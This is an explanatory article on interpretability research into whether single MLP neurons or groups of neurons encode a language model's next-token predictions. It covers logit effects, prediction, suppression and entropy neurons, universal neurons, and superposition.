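# Do groups of neurons jointly encode a language model's next-token predictions?

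## What the question asks: neurons, groups and the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks in the model's fixed vocabulary. The model computes the probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, whose intermediate results include the values of tens of thousands of neurons even in a small model. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's outputs from these values. One open question is whether single neurons encode a prediction or only groups of them do.

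The text "After lunch the children went" might continue with the token "swimming", "hiking" or "home". Someone who can see only the neurons' values might try to predict whether the next token will end in "-ing". If one neuron has a high value before "-ing" tokens and a low value everywhere else, that neuron is enough. But each relevant neuron might be high before only some "-ing" tokens, and also in many unrelated places, so that a usable prediction requires several neurons together. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this case on 32 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, reading the neurons both singly and in groups.

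### From text to probabilities

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers from a learned table. Each position in the text then has its own vector, which the layers update in turn. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, so "children" can affect the prediction made at "went". The MLP then works on each position separately.

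Both parts add their output to the running vector and never overwrite it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

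The neurons sit inside the MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the MLP, without bias terms, as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{in})\,W_{out}$$

Here *x* is the residual stream at one position, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are matrices of learned weights, and *g* is a nonlinear function. (A rescaling step, layer normalisation, comes before the MLP, and most analyses fold it into the weights.) The layer starts by taking the dot product of the stream with each column of $W_{in}$. The result for a column is large when the stream points the same way as that column, so each column works as a pattern detector. Next, *g* acts on every one of these numbers separately. A common choice for *g* is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. The numbers that come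 out are the neuron activations $n_1, n_2, \ldots$, and a neuron is one coordinate of this list. Finally the layer multiplies each activation by the matching row of $W_{out}$, written $w_u$ for neuron *u*, and adds up the results:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u w_u$$

A neuron therefore always writes along the same direction, and only the amount varies with the text. For example, it adds three times its output vector to the stream at an activation of 3 and nothing at an activation of 0.

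An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding, which has a column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit. The softmax function turns logits *z* into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

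$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Only differences between logits affect the token probabilities. If the logit of "swimming" goes up by 1 and the others stay the same, the odds of "swimming" relative to any other token grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7.

The stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logits are also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write this sum with one term for each attention head (each attention layer runs several in parallel), one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. In a weak sense, then, every prediction is a group product, because everything that wrote to the stream contributed to it. Nobody disputes this, so a claim that neurons jointly encode a prediction must mean something more.

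### Why a single neuron is a candidate at all

Single neurons may not mean anything on their own. A list of activations is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and any set of axes can describe the same point. The argument for using the neurons' own axes is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

An MLP without a nonlinearity just multiplies its input by two matrices, $x W_1 W_2$. Inserting a rotation $O$ after the first matrix and its inverse before the second gives $x W_1 O O^{-1} W_2$. This changes the coordinates between the matrices but leaves the output identical for every input. Since the network behaves the same with either set of coordinates, there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for something.

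A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. An example with two neurons shows why. ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU, turns negative numbers into zero, so it takes the point (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the point moves to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the computation depends on which axes *g* works along. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) conclude from this only that neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to be meaningful individually.

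The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. If it were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave in exactly the same way. Its coordinates should therefore be arbitrary, but Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice they are not quite. It provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate during training. This finding gives little reason to prefer stream coordinates to neurons as units of study.

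A privileged basis makes it more likely that individual neurons are meaningful, but doesn't guarantee it. Training doesn't assign any neuron to predict "-ing". Smolensky made the general point in *Proper treatment of connectionism*: training examples specify a network's inputs and desired outputs, but not the values of the hidden units between them. Elhage and colleagues saw good theoretical reasons for optimism about understanding MLP neurons, but they struggled even to form hypotheses about most of them. The exceptions were some neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They suspected superposition, in which a model uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons.

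### Localised, sparse and distributed encoding

The dispute is older than language models. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described two extreme traditions of thought about memory in the brain, one with a neuron for every concept and the other with each concept spread out as in a hologram. Gurnee and colleagues sort the neuroscience into three positions. Local coding is the view that some cells respond to one very specific stimulus, and the famous example is a cell that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Sparse coding is the view that a small subset of cells encodes a feature. Population coding is the view that the responses of a whole brain region are relevant, which in a language model would correspond to needing a full MLP layer to recover one feature.

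In a language model, an encoding is localised if one neuron is enough to read the feature or prediction, and distributed if several neurons must be read together. A distributed encoding is sparse if those neurons are a small fraction of the layer, say ten out of several thousand. There is no sharp line between sparse and fully distributed encodings.

The standard definitions for artificial networks go back to the connectionists, who modelled thought with networks of simple units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a representation local when it uses one unit for each entity. It calls a representation distributed when a pattern over many units represents each entity and each unit helps represent many entities. Later writers often keep only the first of these two conditions. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports van Gelder's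 1991 observation that people use "distributed" in several senses, commonly meaning only that each item takes up many units. Five neurons that each respond to a different kind of "-ing" context, and to nothing else, would be distributed in this loose sense but not in the 1986 sense. Evidence that a prediction needs several neurons therefore does not show that those neurons also help represent other things.

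Hinton and his co-authors also argued that distributed codes are compatible with specialised regions. In their scheme, different modules handle different kinds of thing, and each representation is spread over many units within a module. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". By the same reasoning, "-ing" predictions could be confined to a few late layers of a language model and still be spread over many neurons there.

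Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave the idea a mathematical form that covers both extremes. To store the fact that "actor" is the subject of a sentence, his method multiplies every number in a vector for "actor" by every number in a vector for "subject", then adds the resulting table to the tables for the other words. If each vector has a single nonzero entry, so does the table, and one unit stands for the pair. When the vectors have many nonzero entries, the pair is spread over many units. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted this scheme to the internal vectors of three current language models for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", and it accounted for more than 60% of the variation in each. They fitted whole vectors, so their result does not show how many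 neurons are needed to recover "actor".

### What "jointly encode" can mean

At least three claims go under this phrase, and support for one can leave the others untouched.

One is that the group's activations together give more information about the next token than the activation of any single member. A researcher can test this with linear probes, simple classifiers that compare a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. She fits one probe to each neuron and one to the group, then scores them all on text that wasn't used for fitting, because every extra neuron gives a probe more freedom to fit accidents in its training examples. The group has to beat its *best* member, since beating the average member is easy and shows little.

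Another claim is that the model uses these neurons jointly to make its prediction. A successful probe doesn't establish this, because the probe isn't part of the model. Testing the claim requires setting the neurons' activations to zero or to their average, first one neuron at a time and then the whole group, and measuring how the probability of "-ing" tokens changes. Small effects from the single removals don't refute joint use. Lad and colleagues suspect that many components in the later layers each contribute part of the next-token prediction, and if so, disabling one should rarely do much damage. Evidence for joint use would be a large drop in probability when the whole group is removed, well beyond the drop from removing the same number of comparable neurons outside it.

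The most radical claim is that no neuron in the group stands for anything by itself, and only the combination does. Supporting it requires examining each neuron over a large and varied body of text and finding that the combination has a describable trigger while no single neuron does. This is hard to establish, because an observer may fail to find a description that exists. The claim is also hard to refute, because showing that a neuron responds to exactly one feature requires first deciding what counts as one feature and what counts as a bundle of related ones. Gurnee and colleagues say that the available methods cannot yet settle such questions conclusively.

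One of these claims can be true when another is false, as some invented cases show. Suppose ten neurons are near copies of each other, all high before "-ing" tokens. One of them is nearly as informative as all ten, but the model adds up all ten outputs and may well depend on the total. The model would then use the neurons jointly even though they carry almost no joint information. If instead one neuron is active after forms of "to be" and another after "kept" and "started", the pair predicts "-ing" better than either does alone, although each has a plain meaning. A probe might also find useful information in neurons whose outputs don't affect the scores of "-ing" tokens.

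### The text already read and the token to come

It also matters what the neurons are supposed to encode. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise, for example that the text is Python code. Anyone can check for such a property by reading the input. Many researchers also use "feature" for a property of the coming output, for example that the next token will end in "-ing". Using the word for both is harmless as long as the experiments distinguish the two kinds of property.

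Detecting a cue in the context is easy to confuse with encoding the next-token prediction because the two often occur together. The word "were" makes an "-ing" token more likely, so the activity of a neuron that only detects "were" will predict such tokens better than chance. Comparing contexts that share the cue helps to separate the two. "All morning the children were" is likely to continue with "playing", and "Both answers were" with "correct". A neuron that detects "were" is highly active in both contexts, whereas a neuron tied to the "-ing" prediction should be highly active only in the first. The choice of label also matters. A researcher can label each context with the token that actually follows in the text or with the token the model rates most probable, but when the model guesses wrong, only the second label matches its prediction.

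A neuron's depth in the network also hints at what it does. Lad and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These provisional predictions came little closer to the final one in the early and middle layers, although other researchers using probes have found that properties of the text become increasingly easy to read there. Most of the convergence happened after about the halfway point. Lad and colleagues infer that the earlier layers mainly build up features of the text and the later ones convert them into predictions, with fuzzy boundaries between the stages. If so, a neuron that helps to predict "-ing" is more likely to sit in the second half of the network. Its position alone can't establish what it does, however, and that requires working out which tokens' logits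 its output vector raises.

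## How one neuron changes the probability of a token

Training fixes a neuron's output vector $w_{out}$, so anyone who has the weights can work out which tokens the neuron favours without running the model on any text. Let $u_t$ be the unembedding's column for token *t*. A neuron with activation *a* adds $a\,w_{out}$ to the residual stream, and if nothing afterwards alters that contribution, the logit of *t* changes by

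$$\Delta z_t = a\,(w_{out}\cdot u_t)$$

The term in brackets is the neuron's logit effect on *t*. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a neuron's full logit effect there is a list of 50,257 numbers, which papers usually write as $W_U w_{out}$. The effects of several neurons on one token add up:

$$\Delta z_t = \sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot u_t)$$

Both formulas leave out the final normalisation. Just before the unembedding, the model subtracts the stream's mean and divides by its standard deviation *s*. The actual change is therefore $\Delta z_t / s$, provided that the neuron's output barely changes *s*, which holds for most neurons. The formulas also cover only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. Unless the neuron is in the last layer, later layers can also use the neuron's output and amplify or cancel its effect, and this can't be determined from the neuron's weights alone.

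Suppose the model gives "swimming" a probability of 2%, and one neuron raises its logit by 0.7 while all other logits stay fixed. Since $e^{0.7}$ is about 2, the odds go from 2:98 to about 4:98, and the probability becomes 3.9%. For a starting probability *p* and a total push *δ*, the rule is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\delta}}$$

If four neurons each raise a token's logit by 0.7, the logit rises by 2.8, which multiplies the token's odds by 16.4. Adding the neurons one at a time raises the probability by unequal amounts, from 2% to 3.9%, 7.6%, 14.3% and finally 25.1%. Removing any one of the four lowers the probability by nearly 11 percentage points. Four such losses add up to 43 points, although the four neurons together added only 23. There is no sensible way to divide the final probability among the neurons, whereas each one adds exactly 0.7 to the logit. Researchers therefore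 usually measure neurons' contributions in logits.

### Tokens that neurons promote

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) based a general account of the MLP, also called the feed-forward layer, on this calculation. They first checked whether people could find patterns in the tokens that a neuron raises most. They drew ten random neurons per layer from the smallest GPT-2 and from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, and listed the top 30 tokens for each neuron. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that covered at least four of the 30. The top tokens for one GPT-2 neuron included "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi".

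The students could tie 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, and 55% in the Wikipedia model. When random vectors replaced the neurons' output vectors, the figures were 16% and 23%, so noise could account for some of the patterns but not all of them. Geva and colleagues also tested the summed output of whole layers. Excluding patterns of stopwords and punctuation, the share fell to 12% in GPT-2 and 20% in the Wikipedia model. A single neuron's contribution was therefore easier to describe than the layer's total output, even though the next layer receives the total.

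Geva and colleagues then asked whether a token reaches first place because neurons raise its logit or because they lower its rivals' logits. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they collected cases in which an MLP layer moved the model's final prediction into first place, where it stayed, and cases in which a layer displaced the leading candidate. For each case, they examined the ten neurons with the largest contributions. On average, these neurons raised the winning token's logit by 1.3, and the most favourable of the ten raised it by 8.5. The logits of displaced candidates changed by only 0.1 on average, so these candidates mostly lost first place because other tokens overtook them. Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens, although in their results some neurons in the last few layers strongly lowered the leading candidate's logit.

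### Prediction neurons and suppression neurons

Reading 30 tokens per neuron is slow work, and GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used statistics of the logit effect instead. If $\ell_t$ is a neuron's logit effect on token *t*, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* over the vocabulary, then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(\ell_t-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(\ell_t-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

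Kurtosis raises deviations to the fourth power, so a few extreme tokens can increase it greatly. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 and a skew of 0. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and a neuron's effects on 49,900 of them follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the effects on the other 100 tokens are all +10, the kurtosis is about 16 and the skew is about 1.5. If they are all −10, the kurtosis is the same and the skew is about −1.5.

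A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skew, so it strongly raises a small set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. A suppression neuron has high kurtosis and negative skew, so it strongly lowers a small set. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that raises tokens for years from 1700 to 2050, and another that lowers tokens containing an open parenthesis. They also describe partition neurons, which divide the whole vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. Partition neurons have high variance because they move nearly every token, so kurtosis is the wrong statistic for finding them.

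Prediction neurons become more common after about halfway through these models, but suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore amended the earlier account to say that late MLP layers build predictions by suppressing tokens as well as promoting them.

Unexpectedly, a suppression neuron that lowers the logits of years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think that it becomes active when a year is plausible but uncertain, and keeps the model from giving years too much probability. A probe can therefore use a neuron's activity as good evidence for a token even though the neuron lowers that token's logit. They also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class of tokens, and took this as a sign that the model combines several imperfect estimates.

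Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 (2019), with a check on the Pythia models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds the same kinds of neuron in models that run one block of layers repeatedly, mostly in the final layers that run only once. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tests kurtosis on Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, where other researchers had already identified neurons that each encode a single concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo.

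High kurtosis is therefore a fair sign that a neuron promotes one coherent set of tokens, but the typical neuron doesn't have it. Avrahamy and colleagues suspect that a typical neuron's weights blend several concepts. They wrote a program that searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions with higher kurtosis, and ran it on random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For the input weights, they described each direction in words and tested whether text matching the description activated the neuron more than other text did. Between 46% and 71% of the directions passed, depending on the layer, against about 20% by chance. A neuron whose logit effect is unreadable may therefore combine several readable effects.

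### Neurons that recur from one training run to the next

A readable neuron could still be an accident of one training run. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in the first model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most closely with its own. Some high correlations arise by chance among so many candidates, so they repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons at random, and subtracted the best correlation from that search. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four other models, exceeded 0.5.

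Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, just over 1%, were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Many respond to one particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. In the later layers, nearly all universal neurons are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. So the clearest cases of single neurons with a defined effect on the output recur across training runs, but they are a tiny minority of all neurons.

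The share of neurons that count as universal depends on the cut-off, which Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled basis. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a smaller sample of 5 million tokens to follow five GPT-2 Small models through training. Three quarters of the way through, 5.7% of neurons passed the 0.5 threshold, compared with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Their models come from the same Stanford collection that Gurnee and colleagues appear to have used, so this is more a reanalysis than an independent replication. They also found that most universal neurons stay universal once formed, with over 80% still qualifying at the next checkpoint and over 90% in the last two layers.

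Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's output far more than setting all the non-universal ones to zero. This is surprising, since non-universal neurons make up about 95% of the total, and the result needs to be replicated. Even if it holds, it provides little evidence about prediction neurons near the output, because the effect came disproportionately from the first layer, where neurons mostly identify the current token.

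The difference between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium is also uncertain. Larger models seem to have a smaller share of universal neurons, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this may be an artefact of the method. The method subtracts a chance correlation, which is a maximum over many neurons and may grow with model size. If it grows faster than the genuine correlations, the measured share of universal neurons will shrink even if the neurons are just as universal.

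### The " an" neuron

The best-documented case of one neuron controlling one token is in GPT-2 Large. A model has to choose between " a" and " an" before it has produced the word that determines which is correct. (The space inside the quotation marks is part of the token.) Researchers looking for where the model makes this choice had trouble finding a prompt on which it gave " an" a higher probability than " a". They eventually used a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large then gave " an" a probability of 64%.

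They used the logit lens to track the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" through the model's 36 layers, numbered from 0. The difference rose sharply after the MLP of layer 31. Because this only shows where the difference appears, they tested for causes with activation patching. They changed "apple" to "lemon" in the prompt, which made the model prefer " a". They then ran the lemon prompt again while replacing one layer's activations with those saved from the apple prompt, and measured how much of the original logit difference returned. Among the MLPs, those in layers 0 and 31 restored the most. The first MLP matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so they concentrated on layer 31.

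When the neurons in that layer were patched one at a time, neuron 892 had clearly the largest effect. Restoring it alone recovered 50% of the logit difference, and restoring all 5,120 neurons in the layer recovered 49%, so the other neurons together made no net contribution on this pair of prompts.

The neuron's weights are consistent with this effect. Its output vector has a larger dot product with " an" than with any other token, and no other neuron's output vector matches " an" as closely. When the neuron is active, it adds something close to the vector for " an" to the residual stream, and the unembedding converts this into a higher logit for " an".

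To test whether the link holds beyond one prompt, the researchers ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The trend was noisy. A few other neurons also have fairly large dot products with " an" and may produce some " an" predictions without neuron 892. The data are also limited, because " an" was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times, although the token occurred 12,000 times in the text.

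Searching the weights for other neurons like this gave mixed results. A neuron in layer 28 that seemed dedicated to " though" tracked the prediction of that token poorly, apparently because it also raises the probability of " however". The researchers then looked for neuron-token pairs in which the neuron strongly favours the token and no other neuron favours it nearly as much. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation closely tracked the prediction of its token. These are the most extreme cases in the model, so they don't show how many tokens have a dedicated neuron.

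Finding a single neuron that encodes " an" also doesn't explain how the model predicts that the next word will start with a vowel sound. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) finds that information about the first sound of the following word has a causal effect on the choice of article, and hypothesises that the model predicts the word itself in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examined the same choice in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found internal features that represent the planned word, though very few of them are active in the two smallest models. These features don't appear to raise the article's probability directly, so a later part of the model has to do so. In GPT-2 Large, neuron 892 could be that part. The prediction could then be read from this one neuron, even though other parts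 of the model computed it.

### What the output weights miss

Some important neurons have a logit effect close to zero. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. Its logit effect varies less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model, yet its output vector is among the longest. Training with weight decay penalises large weights, so a vector this long should be useful to the model.

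The neuron acts through the final normalisation. It adds a long vector to the residual stream, in a direction that the unembedding maps to almost zero. This increases the stream's standard deviation *s*, and because the normalisation divides by *s*, everything else in the stream shrinks. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which gives probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If *s* doubles, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The tokens stay in the same order, but the model is less confident. Gurnee and colleagues call this kind of neuron an entropy neuron, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread.

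In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) confirmed the mechanism by fixing a neuron's activation at its average and measuring how much the model's error changed. They did this once with the normalisation free to respond and once with *s* frozen at its original value. Freezing *s* made no real difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of their effect. They also found that the entropy neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely within about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, which the unembedding shrinks to almost zero.

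One of the six is especially active when a passage repeats itself and the model can copy from earlier text. Holding its activation down on repeated text reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron seems to guard against confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models as large as Llama 2 7B. They also identified token-frequency neurons, which shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These do act on the logits directly, but they affect the entire vocabulary, so a search for small sets of favoured tokens is likely to miss them.

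Later studies support this mechanism but leave the role of entropy neurons less clear. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 without normalisation, which entropy neurons need to have their effect. These versions are overconfident, but the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so these neurons can't account for the change in confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), ablating entropy neurons switched a model between relying on the prompt and relying on stored knowledge more often than ablating random neurons did. Rescaling the logits should hardly ever change how the tokens rank, so entropy neurons probably have some token-specific effect as well.

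In early layers, a neuron may lower a token's logit for reasons unrelated to the prediction. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) studied Meta's 2022 OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. It looked for neurons that activate if and only if the current token is one of a handful, usually variants of one word. The largest model has 5,351 of them. More than 80% of these neurons write in a direction that points away from the tokens that activate them.

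Such a neuron's effect on the logits makes it look like a suppression neuron that stops the model from repeating a word. Voita and colleagues instead interpret it as clearing the current token from the stream. The stream at each position starts as the current token's vector and has to end up pointing to the next token, so the model has to remove the old token at some stage. OPT uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, so the output weights alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

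Most recent open models add a further complication, because their MLPs have a gate. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined 12 such models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. A gated neuron reads the stream *x* with two vectors and multiplies the results:

$$a = g(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)$$

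In GPT-2, a neuron's activation can be large only if it is positive, since GELU never falls below about −0.17. In the gated formula, the second factor can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. One neuron in OLMo-7B raises " when" if its activation is negative and lowers it if the activation is positive. Reversing the signs of both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ doesn't change a gated neuron's behaviour, but it turns positive skew into negative skew. The output weights in these models therefore show which tokens a neuron affects, but telling whether it promotes or suppresses them requires its activations on real text.

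## Superposition: more features than neurons

Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons that seem to blend several concepts. The idea is that the layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. If this is right, ambiguous neurons are normal, and recovering one feature will often require reading several neurons together.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

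Suppose every feature has its own direction in a layer's activation space. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. The dot product of this vector with one feature's direction recovers that feature's strength. This recovery is exact if all the directions are at right angles to one another, but a space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* such directions.

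Allowing angles slightly off 90 degrees makes room for far more, and the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with *m*. The cost is interference, since the dot product for one feature now also picks up a little of every other feature present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a lower limit on the total. For *n* directions $w_i$ of length 1 in *m* dimensions,

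$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}$$

Each feature's share is therefore at least $(n-m)/m$ on average. Each of GPT-2 Small's MLP layers has 3,072 neurons. If a layer of that width represented 30,720 features, the average share would be at least 9. If every feature were present with strength 1 and a random sign, the interference in a typical reading would have a standard deviation of 3, too large to reliably detect a signal of 1. If only 30 other features were present, the standard deviation could be as low as 0.09.

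Superposition thus depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present at any one time. Language seems to satisfy this condition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that language models contain information about people as obscure as some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) relates superposition to compressed sensing, a field older than language models that studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a small number of measurements. If *k* features are present at once, recovering them by searching for the sparsest explanation takes a number of dimensions roughly proportional to *k*. Recovering them with one fixed linear map that works for every combination of *k* features takes nearly $k^2$ dimensions.

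### A model small enough to check

These results show that a suitable arrangement exists, but not that training finds it. Since nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, Elhage and colleagues made artificial data with known features. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into *m* numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

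$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Column *i* of *W* is the direction of feature *i*. The entries of $W^TW$ are the dot products between these directions, so the off-diagonal entries are the interference between features. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance that the researchers assign to each feature.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. With $W = [1, 0]$ the model stores the first feature and drops the second. With $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias it stores both, in opposite directions:

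- The input (0.8, 0) gives $h = 0.8$. Multiplying by $W^T$ gives (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0), which is correct.
- The input (0, 0.5) gives $h = -0.5$ and an output of (0, 0.5), also correct.
- The input (0.8, 0.5) gives $h = 0.3$ and an output of (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both features.

The shared code fails only when both features are present. Shi and colleagues compare sharing with dropping one feature, for independent features that are each present (1) with probability *p* and absent (0) otherwise. Dropping one feature gives an expected squared error of *p*, while sharing gives $2p^2$, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

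ReLU is essential here because the best linear reading of *h* captures only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the layer represents.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a dot product of −0.5. If one feature is present with strength *t*, the three readings are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, and ReLU again removes the errors. If all three are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and *h* is zero, so no readout can distinguish this input from one with no features present.

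With five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, the directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners have a dot product of +0.31, and ReLU doesn't remove positive interference. The trained model uses a slightly negative bias to remove small values, and longer vectors to compensate for the loss.

### Which features have to share

These models either ignore a feature, store it in superposition or give it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues studied models with two features and one dimension, varying how often the features occurred and how important the second one was, and found sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. In models with 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, the less important features were the first to share dimensions, and the most important ones did so only when the data were very sparse.

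Frequency has a similar effect. When the feature at one corner of the pentagon becomes more frequent, the other four directions move away from it, which reduces interference with it. When it becomes rarer, they move closer. If it is rare enough, the model stops representing it and arranges the remaining four as two opposite pairs. Important and frequent features therefore tend to overlap less with others, while rare ones overlap more or are not represented at all.

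The amount of room can be expressed as a fraction of a dimension:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. The value is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair, and 2/5 for each feature at a corner of the pentagon. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, many features clustered at fractions like these. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this regular geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model.

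The hidden layer *h* in this model has no nonlinearity, so, like the residual stream, it has no preferred axes and therefore no neurons in the sense used here. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to it and trained models with ten features and five neurons. With dense features, the neurons tended to represent one feature each. More neurons became polysemantic as sparsity increased, and at some sparsity levels the same model had both kinds. They acknowledge a weakness in the experiment, which is that copying an input doesn't require a nonlinear hidden layer, so the trained model uses the ReLU as little as possible.

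An invented example shows how four neurons whose activations are never negative could represent six features. Four neurons form six different pairs, and each feature activates one pair with strength 1. Each neuron then responds to three features, so its activation alone can't show which one is present. But subtracting 1 from the summed activations of neurons 1 and 2 gives 1 when only their feature is present, and zero or less when any other single feature is present. The same calculation works for every pair. It fails when two features with no neuron in common occur together, because all four neurons are then active and all six features appear to be present.

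### Polysemantic neurons, rotated axes and redundancy

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons. If every feature activates at least one neuron, a layer in superposition must have some polysemantic neurons, because at least two features must activate the same one. But a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without being in superposition.

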